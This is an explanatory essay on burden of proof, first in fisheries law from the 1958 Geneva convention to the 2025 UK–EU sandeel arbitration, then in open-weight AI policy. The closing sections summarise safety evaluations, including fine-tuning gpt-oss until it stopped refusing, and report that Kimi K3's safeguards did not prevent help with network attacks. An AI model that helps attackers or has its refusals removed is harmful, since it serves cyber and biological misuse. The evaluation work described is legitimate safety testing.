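The Geneva convention was meant for every country. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on Fishing and Conservation of the Living Resources* (1958) keeps the freedom to fish on the high seas but makes it subject to the interests of coastal states. Article 6 attaches rights to the "special interest" that had passed by a single vote in Rome. A coastal state may take part in any research and regulation in the high seas next to its territorial waters, even if it has no boats there. If it asks for talks on conservation, the countries whose boats fish there must negotiate.

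Article 7 deals with what happens when the talks fail. After six months without agreement, the coastal state may adopt conservation measures on its own, and these are valid for other states only if:

- there is a need to apply them urgently "in the light of the existing knowledge of the fishery";
- they rest on "appropriate scientific findings";
- they do not discriminate "in form or in fact" against foreign fishermen.

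This test required less than proof of overfishing. In disputes between countries fishing the same stock, Article 10 required findings that "demonstrate the necessity" of conservation. A coastal state acting under Article 7 needed a scientific basis for its measures, but it could argue that they were urgent based on what was known at the time.

Any party to a dispute could take it to a special commission of five experts from uninvolved countries. If the parties did not agree on the experts within three months, the United Nations Secretary-General had another three to choose them. The commission then had five months to rule, or eight if necessary, and its majority decision was binding. A ruling could therefore come as late as fourteen months after the request. If the stock or the fishing methods later changed substantially, a party could reopen the case once two years had passed.

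The coastal state's measures stayed in force while the case was pending. The commission could suspend them only if prima facie evidence (evidence that is convincing at first sight) made it apparent that there was no urgent need for them, so the burden during this period lay on the fleet's government. The convention has no rule for who loses if the experts still cannot tell at the end whether the measures meet the conditions. It would probably be the coastal state, since the measures are valid "only if" they do.

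In the earlier example, a coastal state that has to prove a decline will probably wait six seasons, by which time 298 tonnes of fish remain. If it could instead act after one season, on catch records and a reasonable estimate of growth, 470 tonnes would remain. Limiting the total catch to 99 tonnes would then stop the decline.

### How the default changed hands

The International Law Commission's draft for the United Nations set the condition that "scientific evidence shows" an urgent need for conservation, and it let a coastal state's measures apply during arbitration. In Geneva, two groups of states tried to rewrite this interim rule in opposite directions. Nine European states, including Britain, Norway, Portugal and Spain, wanted to protect the fishing fleets, while eleven others, including Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Indonesia and Yugoslavia, wanted to strengthen the coastal states. The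 United Nations' *Annexes* (1958) reprint both proposals.

| | Nine European states | Eleven other states |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measures apply | Failed talks and twelve months' notice | Six months of failed talks |
| Evidence of need | "Scientific evidence shows" a need for conservation | An urgent need in light of existing knowledge |
| During a dispute | The measures wait for a ruling | The measures apply |

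The European plan did let a coastal state request a quick provisional decision in an emergency, but the boats would have carried on as before until the state won one. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Third Committee* (1958), the committee on fishing adopted the eleven states' version and never voted on the European one. The article passed first by 27 votes to 22, with 8 abstentions, and then by 34 to 20 on the second reading. The United States, Greece and Pakistan had proposed letting the special commission suspend disputed measures without conditions. The committee allowed this for other disputes, but for coastal measures it added the condition about prima facie evidence.

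The delegates at Rome had left open whether a country that believed a stock was in danger could act before arguing its case. Three years later, coastal states had won the right to do so.

### Equal rules, but no right to exclude

The coastal state could not exclude boats because they were foreign. It could cap the total catch, close a spawning ground or require wider mesh, as long as its own fishermen followed the same rule. The words "in fact" presumably ruled out measures that looked neutral but affected only foreigners, such as a ban on a type of vessel that no local owner had. Article 5 also gave newcomers the right to join a fishery that others already regulated, provided that their governments applied the existing measures within seven months of notice.

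This was the reverse of abstention, but the United States and Canada sought both. They proposed a general article under which newcomers would have to stay out of a fully used stock, even while a dispute about it was pending. Coastal states would be exempt off their own shores. The two countries later reduced the proposal to a resolution, which passed in committee by 38 votes to 17, but the full conference rejected it.

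Their version also required more evidence than the Tokyo convention, because the countries already fishing would have had to show that the yield depended on their conservation program. Van Cleve doubted that anyone could prove this absolutely. A salmon manager can restrict the nets and soon afterward count the fish that reach the spawning streams, but a halibut catch may include twenty or more age groups, so the effect of a rule would take many years to appear.

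Iceland, where fish products made up 97% of exports, raised the harder question of what would happen if a well-managed stock still did not yield enough for everyone who wanted to fish it. It proposed preferential rights for a people "overwhelmingly dependent" on coastal fisheries. This proposal also passed in committee, by 29 votes to 21, and then failed in the full conference. Delegates sympathized with Iceland but could not find a definition that would cover it and exclude other claimants.

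Schaefer (1970), in *Some Recent Developments concerning Fishing and the Conservation of the Living Resources*, thought this was where the Geneva system failed. Schaefer, the biologist whose theory had given maximum sustainable yield its scientific footing, wrote that the convention was a quite adequate basis for conservation, but that governments were mainly arguing about who would get the fish. Neither better evidence about a stock nor a different burden of proof could settle that question.

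### A procedure that nobody used

The convention came into force in March 1966, but by October 1968 the only countries with substantial sea fisheries that had ratified it were Australia, Mexico, Portugal, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union and its allies refused compulsory arbitration, and the conference had barred countries from opting out of it. Others disliked the powers the convention gave to coastal states. Japan stayed out, as did Chile, Ecuador and Peru, which already claimed waters out to 200 miles and had little to gain from a right to impose equal rules.

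The two objections were hard to meet together. Coastal states got the power to act first because fleets could take the dispute to neutral arbitrators afterwards, and a government that disliked either provision rejected both. In 1970 Schaefer reported that nobody had tried the arbitration procedure, and no state appears to have used it since. So nobody knows whether the five experts would have applied the test strictly or leniently.

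Meanwhile fishing grew faster than any negotiator had planned for. Chapman, in *The Theory and Practice of International Fishery Development-Management*, put the world catch at about 20 million tonnes in 1950 and 64 million in 1968. Those totals include inshore boats' catches, but he attributed part of the growth to freezing and processing at sea, which let vessels fish far from home for long periods.

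European factory trawlers began fishing for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in large numbers in the late 1950s. The annual catch, which had long stayed near or below 300,000 tonnes, climbed to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign boats took most of it. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes. An international commission for the northwest Atlantic was supposed to prevent this, but it depended on its members' consent. Its first total limit for northern cod, for 1973, was more than 650,000 tonnes, and the boats could find only a little over half of that.

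The Geneva convention might have helped if countries such as Canada and the Soviet Union had joined. Canada signed it but never ratified it, so it could not use Article 7. If it had ratified, it could have imposed an urgent catch limit on Portuguese boats but not on Soviet ones, and a limit that binds only some fleets mostly leaves more fish for the others.

### Two hundred miles, and cod again

Coastal states instead extended their own fishing limits. By 1969, according to Schaefer, 66 countries claimed control over fishing out to twelve miles, and only 16 still kept to three. Iceland extended its limit to 200 miles in 1975, and Canada and the United States did the same in early 1977. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made the practice general law by establishing the exclusive economic zone, in which the coastal state controls fishing out to 200 nautical miles.

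The coastal state decides how many fish anyone may catch within its zone. Article 61 requires it to consider the best scientific evidence available and to prevent overexploitation from endangering stocks. Article 62 requires it to give other countries access to any surplus that its own boats cannot take. But the state also judges how much its own boats can take, so it can usually keep foreign boats out by finding that there is no surplus.

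A fleet's government has little recourse. Article 297 exempts decisions about the allowable catch and the surplus from binding settlement. If a coastal state has manifestly failed to protect a stock from serious danger, or has arbitrarily refused to set a catch limit or share a surplus, another country can demand conciliation. The conciliators' report is not binding, and they may not substitute their own judgment for the coastal state's. The coastal state can now adopt a measure without proving to neutral experts that it is urgent, scientific and fair. The change went further for salmon. Article 66 confines nearly all salmon fishing to waters within 200 miles of a coast, which gave the United States most of what it had wanted from abstention without requiring it to meet a test.

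Northern cod did not recover after Canada cut foreign fishing sharply, which suggests that the burden of proof was not the main thing wrong with the old system. The stock seemed to be recovering at first, as catches rose again to roughly 250,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s, most of them now Canadian. But government scientists were overestimating the stock. They relied partly on the catch rates of trawlers, which can stay high in a shrinking stock because cod gather in dense shoals and crews get better at finding them. Inshore fishermen complained for years that their catches were falling.

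The scientists revised their estimates in 1989, and their usual target for safe fishing then implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set the limit at 235,000. It faced no foreign veto and had no outside judge to persuade, but a lower limit would now hurt its own citizens. Excluding Spanish or Soviet boats had lost Canadian ministers few votes, whereas halving the quota would have closed fish plants in Newfoundland.

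Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse of northern cod, although most think overfishing contributed more. Canada closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, at first for two years, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. It reopened the fishery in 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, a little over 2% of the 1968 catch.

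## Fishing rules that made fleets show safety first, and a 2025 test of a coastal ban

In 1989, the UN General Assembly tried putting the burden of proof on fleets that used driftnets, which hang in the water like a curtain and entangle whatever swims into them. Crews set the nets in the afternoon on the high seas, beyond any country's 200-mile zone, and began hauling them in before dawn. In the South Pacific, the nets were typically 40 kilometers long and 10 to 15 meters deep (Hewison 1993, *The Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets*). The crews were fishing for tuna or squid, but the nets also caught seabirds, dolphins, turtles and salmon.

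### A moratorium with a way out

*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989) recommended moratoria on all large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by June 30, 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or have it lifted, if governments took effective measures to prevent the "unacceptable impact" of the nets there. Those measures had to be based on "statistically sound analysis" carried out jointly by the countries with an interest in the region's fish.

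If the evidence was still missing at the deadline, the boats had to stop. Until then they could fish, but the Assembly wanted driftnet fishing to stop expanding immediately and to end sooner in the South Pacific, by July 1991. The fleets' governments could not meet the condition alone, because the analysis had to be joint and a coastal state that wanted the nets gone could refuse to agree. The Assembly also did not define an unacceptable impact.

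Large numbers of Japanese and Taiwanese driftnet boats appeared in the South Pacific in 1988. According to Hewison, their number almost doubled in the next fishing season and tripled in the one after that. In the earlier example, a coastal state needed six seasons of surveys to have a better-than-even chance of proving a decline. With the fleet growing so fast, the South Pacific governments did not wait for that kind of proof and opened a regional driftnet ban for signature in November 1989. By then more than 1,000 boats were using large driftnets around the world.

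### What the observers found

For the 1990 season, the members of the International North Pacific Fisheries Commission placed 10 Canadian, 35 American and 29 Japanese observers on Japanese squid boats. *Incidental catch of marine birds in the north pacific high seas driftnet fisheries* (Johnson, Shaffer and Gould, 1993) used observer data to estimate that North Pacific driftnets took about 416,000 seabirds that year, 80% of them in the Japanese squid fishery. Most were shearwaters and Laysan albatrosses.

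The estimate is rough because it treats the nets observers watched as a random sample of all driftnet fishing in the North Pacific, but Johnson and colleagues found that by-catch depended significantly on which boat an observer was aboard. The salmon figures had a similar weakness. *Estimation of salmonid bycatch in the 1989 Japanese squid driftnet fishery* reports that observers watched too few nets in one part of the fishery, especially early in the month, when the boats there were most likely to catch salmon.

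Burke, Freeberg and Miles (1994), in *United Nations Resolutions on Driftnet Fishing*, drew the opposite conclusion from the observer data, arguing that by-catch rates in the squid fisheries were among the lowest in any known fishery. They also argued that the Assembly ignored most of the data under political pressure, mainly from the United States. Their claim about rates is compatible with the figure of 416,000 birds, since a low rate across a very large fishery still adds up to a large number. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the bird populations could withstand the loss, which depends on how large they are and how fast they breed. The same number of deaths might have little effect on an abundant shearwater but devastate a rare species.

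Rare species also show how hard it is to prove that a fishery does no harm. Suppose observers watch a tenth of a fleet's nets, chosen at random, and the fleet drowns 28 whales of a rare species in a season, each in a different net. The chance that the observers see none of them is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. At the usual level of confidence, a season without a sighting therefore shows only that the fleet killed no more than about 28 whales. If observers watched half of the nets, that limit would fall to four, and it would reach zero only if they watched every net.

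### How the Assembly judged the evidence

In its second resolution, the UN General Assembly (1991) came close to asking for zero impact, whereas in 1989 it had asked only for measures to prevent an unacceptable impact. It noted that some members had reviewed the best available data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact" threatening conservation. It added that the evidence had not shown that the impact could be "fully prevented". The resolution called on countries to halve driftnet fishing by June 30, 1992, and to stop it everywhere on the high seas by the end of that year. It did not repeat the earlier clause about avoiding or lifting the moratorium.

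The text of the resolution partly answers Burke, Freeberg and Miles. Scientists had reviewed the jointly collected North Pacific data at a meeting in Canada in June 1991 and presented them in Tokyo that November, a month before the vote, so the data were at least available to governments. And under the 1989 terms, even if by-catch rates were low, someone had to show that the remaining damage was acceptable, and nobody had done so to the other governments' satisfaction.

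This does not answer the complaint about procedure, because nobody had told the fleets how many bird or dolphin deaths would be acceptable, and some of the governments judging them had already called for a ban. In *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research, Technology and Management*, Garcia calls the 1989 resolution a radical application of precaution. He considers the proposal rational but notes that critics had found flaws in how governments carried it out, which seems fair.

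In the summer of 1991, six Japanese squid boats tried setting their nets two meters below the surface. Hayase and Yatsu (1993), in *Preliminary report of a squid subsurface driftnet experiment in the north Pacific*, found that the boats caught far fewer seabirds, but also far fewer squid. The results for dolphins, fur seals and turtles varied from boat to boat. Under the 1989 resolution, a change like this might have kept a region open, but the Assembly called for the full moratorium a few months after the experiment.

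The fleets bore the cost. Japan and Taiwan stopped issuing licenses, and South Korea docked its driftnet boats and converted them. The Assembly acknowledged that the communities involved would suffer but did not provide for compensation. Its resolutions do not themselves bind governments, as Salem Press's *Great Events from History* points out, and the fleets stopped largely because of political pressure, including heavy lobbying by the United States. By December 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a United Nations committee noted "substantial progress".

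Some driftnet fishing continued in the Mediterranean and the Bay of Biscay. The European Community limited nets there to 2.5 kilometers but let established boats use nets of up to five kilometers until the end of 1993. The exemption would then expire unless scientific evidence showed the absence of "any ecological risk". No fishery could pass that test, so the deadline was in effect final.

### Caution without a ban

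The driftnet dispute influenced the wording of a treaty that governments negotiated from 1993 to 1995 on fish that cross the 200-mile line or migrate long distances. Garcia reports that many governments equated the "precautionary principle" with a moratorium and thought it too radical for fishing. They agreed instead on a precautionary "approach", under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures.

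Article 6 of the resulting Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) requires states to be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". They must decide in advance which levels of stock or fishing would be dangerous and what they will do if a fishery reaches them. In a new fishery they must adopt cautious limits on catch and effort as soon as possible, and keep them until there are enough data to assess the effect of fishing. The fishery can then grow gradually. An annex treats the rate of fishing that produces the maximum sustainable yield, which had been the goal of the Rome conference, as a minimum standard for a limit that fleets should not exceed.

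Under Article 6, the interim default is to fish under a limit. In the earlier example, with 500 tonnes of fish and a sustainable catch of 100, a government might allow a catch of 50 tonnes while scientists study the stock. After one season the stock would grow to 550 tonnes. If the limit proved too strict, the fleet would have lost some income, but many of the fish it left behind would still be there to catch.

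Such a limit also gives fleets a reason to help with research. Garcia describes how the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments around the North Atlantic, recommended cautious catch limits for stocks that it could not assess reliably. This implied that fleets could catch more only if better information justified it. He also reports a proposal to vary the burden of proof with the danger. Developers would face a strong burden if uncertainty was high and the damage might be serious or irreversible. If the possible losses were neither serious nor irreversible, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would be enough.

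Paul Dayton, a marine ecologist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, went further in *Reversal of the Burden of Proof in Fisheries Management* (1998), arguing that those who exploit marine resources should have to show that they cause no ecologically significant long-term changes. Much of his case concerned statistical errors. Scientists usually guard against reporting an effect that does not exist, which makes them more likely to miss one that does. Dayton thought missing a real effect was worse for the sea, because an unnecessary limit on fishing can be lifted quickly, while a damaged ecosystem may take decades to recover.

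Dayton did not ask fleets to prove zero impact, which would have ended fishing. But someone would have to decide which changes are significant, the question that the Assembly had left open for driftnets. FAO warns in its guidelines that complex analyses are often impossible or too expensive for small fisheries, and it suggests simpler precautions such as closing some areas. If every fishing community had to prove its own case, large companies would be most likely to succeed.

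Courts do not reverse the burden of proof just because a treaty calls for precaution. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that a Uruguayan mill was polluting the river between them, and argued that precaution obliged Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. In 2010 the court accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting their treaty, but did not accept that it operated as "a reversal of the burden of proof". Argentina had to establish its own claims, although the court expected Uruguay to cooperate in providing evidence. The judges found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution. Governments therefore have to write it into their rules if they want whoever starts an activity to bear the burden.

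### An ocean closed before the boats arrived

Nine countries and the European Union adopted a similar rule for the central Arctic Ocean in the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, which they signed in 2018 and which came into force on June 25, 2021. The parties include the five countries whose waters surround the area and distant fishing powers such as China, Japan and South Korea. No party may let its boats fish there commercially unless an international fisheries body has adopted rules for managing the stocks sustainably, or the parties themselves have agreed on interim rules.

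The agreement also leaves the burden of production, the duty to supply evidence, with the governments. The parties had two years to set up a joint research program to find out whether the area has, or might one day have, fish that boats could catch sustainably, and how fishing would affect the rest of the ecosystem. They must share their data and hold scientific meetings at least every two years. A party may allow small-scale exploratory fishing only on the basis of sound research and after notifying the others. The text does not set a budget or require fishing companies to pay for the research.

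To open the fishery, the parties would first have to consider whether there were enough fish to support sustainable fishing, taking account of precaution and the effects on the ecosystem. They could then start negotiating a new management body. Once negotiations had begun and the parties had agreed on ways to keep the stocks sustainable, they could adopt interim rules that allowed some fishing. Decisions of substance require consensus, meaning that no party formally objects, so a single government can keep the ocean closed even if the science is favorable.

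The agreement runs for 16 years, until June 2037, and then continues for five years at a time unless a party formally objects. At that point the advantage shifts to governments that want to fish, because any one of them can end the agreement without showing that fishing would be safe. Any party can leave earlier on six months' notice. It would still have duties under the Fish Stocks Agreement and the law of the sea, but these are weaker than a ban.

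The parties gave up little by adopting the ban. Its preamble records their belief that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future. Griffith (2021), in *The International Agreement to Prevent Unregulated Fishing in the High Seas*, notes that only heavy icebreakers could previously reach these waters. The parties had no fleet to lay up, no crews to compensate and no fish plants to close, whereas the driftnet moratorium affected more than 1,000 boats.

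Where nobody can fish, a ban gives up little but also prevents no harm, so the case for one depends on the period when the ice first lets boats in. Waiting a few years for surveys would then give up a small part of the catch that a healthy stock could provide over decades, while a fleet that arrived before the scientists might deplete a stock that nobody had measured. In the terms of the earlier formula, *G* would be small relative to *L*, so even a modest probability of harm would justify waiting. The parties agreed to this before any of them had boats there to protect. The agreement will face a harder test if one of them finds valuable fish there shortly before 2037.

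### Sandeels in the North Sea

Sandeels are small fish that puffins, kittiwakes and many larger fish eat, and that boats catch for fishmeal and oil. On March 26, 2024, the UK government closed English waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing and the Scottish government closed all Scottish waters, both to leave more food for seabirds. According to The Fish Site, EU boats, mainly Danish, had held 97% of the sandeel quota in UK waters.

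The EU took the dispute to arbitration under its post-Brexit trade agreement with the UK. Both sides had promised in the agreement to base fishing measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to have regard to the principle that measures should be proportionate and non-discriminatory. They had also guaranteed each other's boats access to their waters for an adjustment period. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025) describes the case as the first full hearing under the agreement's dispute procedure. The grounds stayed closed while three arbitrators considered the case.

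The UK needed scientific advice of adequate quality and a "rational or objective relationship" between that advice and the closure. It did not have to prove that the closure would save seabirds. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) explains that the EU had to show that any flaws in the advice were serious enough to change the results. The arbitrators would not offer their own scientific advice or work out what they would have done in the government's place.

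Much of the argument was about a computer model of the North Sea ecosystem. Two scientists had spent six years developing the model, which was published in 2007, and an international working group had approved a revised version in 2015. British government agencies then added data up to 2020 and simulated different levels of sandeel fishing. They calculated that an average of 58% of the North Sea sandeel catch in 2003–2020 had come from UK waters, and used that figure to choose the simulation closest to a closure. That simulation predicted a rise of 6% to 8% in the total weight of seabirds.

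The EU said the model exaggerated the benefits. It objected to how the agencies had estimated deaths from fishing, and to how they had grouped sandeels of different ages together and different kinds of seabird together. It also said the model left out where the birds feed and assumed constant fishing until 2100, even though the rules reduce fishing when stocks are low. The UK replied that constant fishing was a standard convention for comparing scenarios, not a forecast. The arbitrators said they did not have enough evidence to tell whether the assumption was a flaw, so the EU lost the point because it had the burden of proof.

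The arbitrators accepted that the updated model was not the version the working group had approved, but they still rejected the EU's claim about the science. The treaty did not require a model. The Scottish government had relied on a review of published research, which the EU agreed was among the best available advice, though it denied that the review justified closing all Scottish waters.

Because the arbitrators found the UK's science adequate, they did not decide whether the precautionary approach would have justified the closure if the science had been inadequate. The UK argued that it would have. The EU answered that a government cannot fall back on precaution when it could reasonably have obtained better advice. The UK did concede that a government could not in good faith rely on precaution if it had deliberately avoided readily available information. Without such a limit, a coastal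 state would benefit from not studying a fishery it wanted to close.

### Good science and a disproportionate ban

The science claim was only one of the EU's complaints. The court's summary, *PCA Case No. 2024-45* (2025), gives these results:

| Did the closure break this duty? | English waters | Scottish waters |
|---|---|---|
| Base measures on the best available scientific advice | No | No |
| Have regard to proportionality | Yes | No |
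| Have regard to non-discrimination | No | No |
| Give EU boats full access | Yes, because of the breach on proportionality | No |

The treaty lists scientific advice and proportionality as separate principles, which makes sense because a model can estimate how much seabirds would gain from a closure but can't determine whether that gain is worth the loss of a fishery. The arbitrators therefore weighed benefits against costs, and considered alternative measures, separately for English and Scottish waters. According to the UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report*, the decision on English waters failed because ministers had not given enough consideration to the EU's rights during the adjustment period.

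The duty to consider proportionality counters a coastal state's temptation to disregard losses abroad, which the burden of proof does not address. Both closures applied to every boat, so the arbitrators did not find them discriminatory, but nearly all of the quota belonged to foreign boats. The duty requires the government to take their losses into account.

The ruling does not oblige the government to change its decision. The treaty requires each side to "have regard to" proportionality, so the breach was in how ministers reached the decision. Europêche, which represents EU fishing companies, said in a statement reported by Baird Maritime that it hoped the ruling would help its members regain access. The UK had to comply immediately and tell the EU within 30 days how it was doing so (EU Reporter, 2025). Ministers received new advice on May 13, 2025 (UK Government, 2025), and in June the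 government told the EU that it had complied. The English grounds stayed closed, so EU boats did not regain the fishery even though the EU had won on proportionality.

### Do managed stocks do better?

Stocks that scientists assess and governments manage seem to be in better condition. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, compiled estimates for stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch and found that, on average, these stocks were growing. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and fish were half as abundant.

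FAO's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks also found large differences between regions. About 93% of stocks in the northeast Pacific were fished sustainably, compared with 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Worldwide, just over a third of stocks were overfished.

Some of the apparent success may come from errors in the assessments. Edgar and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, compared earlier and later estimates for 230 fisheries. They found that scientists had often overestimated the size of depleted stocks, and that some reported recoveries had not happened.

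Even if the stocks are as healthy as they look, the comparison cannot show what the burden of proof contributed. Countries that can afford surveys can usually also afford patrol boats, observers and payments to retire surplus vessels. Scientists tend to assess large and valuable stocks, which governments have more reason to protect. Some governments began strict management only after a collapse, when stocks had plenty of room to recover.

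Fisheries in the northeast Pacific did well without a rule that every fleet prove its fishing was harmless. The United States manages much of that region. Its regional councils propose catch limits, and since 2006 the law has barred them from proposing limits above the level their scientific advisers recommend. Canadian ministers had no such constraint in 1989, when they set the cod limit at nearly twice the figure that the scientists' target implied.

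## Open-weight models: publish unless someone shows added harm

In the common account of the 1955 Rome conference, foreign boats could fish off any coast until the coastal state proved overfishing. The closest position in AI policy is that developers should be free to publish a model's weights unless whoever wants to stop them can show that publication would add to the harm people can already do.

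Much of the American technology industry took roughly this position in July 2026. Beijing-based Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones, and had promised to publish its weights. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), some Trump administration officials reportedly wanted to limit open models, and the Commerce Department had considered blocking Chinese ones the year before. In the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They didn't specify who would judge the evidence or exactly how much proof would be enough, but requiring "demonstrated" harms is a demanding standard, because the clearest way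 to demonstrate a harm is to show that it has already happened.

### Why its holders want to publish

The companies' main argument is that publishing models promotes competition. A startup or university can build on a published model without training its own or paying a frontier developer for every task. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that the computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The signatories argue that rivalry among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

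Published weights also offer privacy and independence. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. It can adapt the model to its needs, and it does not have to worry that a supplier will raise the price or withdraw the version it relies on.

Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and they need continued access to the same model to repeat an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, and that some research questions also require the training data, which most developers of open models do not publish.

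The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. They reply that closed models are not safe by default either, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

Both sides have plain commercial interests. Nvidia, which published the letter on its website, sells the chips that open models run on. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they mostly offer closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic did not want to ban open weights as a category but wanted safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thought that testing before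 release should settle whether a model helps attackers more than defenders, and that nobody should assume the answer. Both camps ask for evidence but differ over what developers may do before anyone has it.

### How to measure added harm

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little marginal risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and worked through two examples.

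| Step | Finding flaws in software to attack | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or celebrities |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
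| 3. Assess existing defenses | Defenders run similar tools, repair flaws and pay outsiders to report them | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real cases; users can tune a model to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily defenses could improve | AI also strengthens the defenders' tools | Some models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their spread |
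| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access and keep investing | People will go on misusing models already released |
| **Added risk in early 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said the incomplete studies did not by themselves show an added risk, though this did not make them wrong.

The framework describes what a complete showing contains, but not who must supply it or what developers may do while a study is incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues also say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits of publishing and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

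The result also depends on the baseline. An analyst can compare an open model with the internet, with existing open models, or with the same model offered as a hosted service. A model might add a great deal to what people can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with existing open models. When the baseline is a hosted service, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the company's safeguards work, since users often find ways around them, known as jailbreaks.

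### The American decision to watch and wait

President Biden ordered a government study of open weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published the study as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) the following July. NTIA considered restricting publication, monitoring models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended no restrictions "at this time".

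The NTIA found too little evidence to determine definitively either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as writing that even with a perfect forecast of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The default of allowing publication therefore stood. Developers went on publishing, and the government took on the work of gathering evidence.

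NTIA's advice and Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that open models added little to the risk of hacking both concerned the models of 2024. In January 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open weights. A year later, some of his officials were considering limits, mainly because the leading open models were Chinese. Congress had passed no law against publishing weights by early December 2026.

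Kimi K3 was a test of how well monitoring works. Moonshot offered the model as a service from July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested it and issued the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to break into a simulated company network in a long series of steps. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open model for hacking as of June, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

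The steps vary in difficulty, so 17 steps do not necessarily represent about 50% more progress than 11. But the agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

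Two governments produced evidence of added capability within eleven days, while the model was still available only as a hosted service. This suggests that added capability can sometimes be shown before the weights are published. The evidence did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights, because neither agency could forbid a company in Beijing to publish them.

### OpenAI tests its own model first

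Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tried to show how much harm they would add, though no law required it to prove anything beforehand. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company set itself. The first was whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High meant that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

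Developers had previously reported mostly how often a model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from open weights, because anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker was an expert with millions of dollars' worth of computing but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

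For comparison, they used three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High level. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others. It generally did better than the open models, though often only slightly. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

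Training on hacking puzzles barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level, and the company published it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. A rule against any added harm could have blocked the release, but one against only substantial harm would have allowed it.

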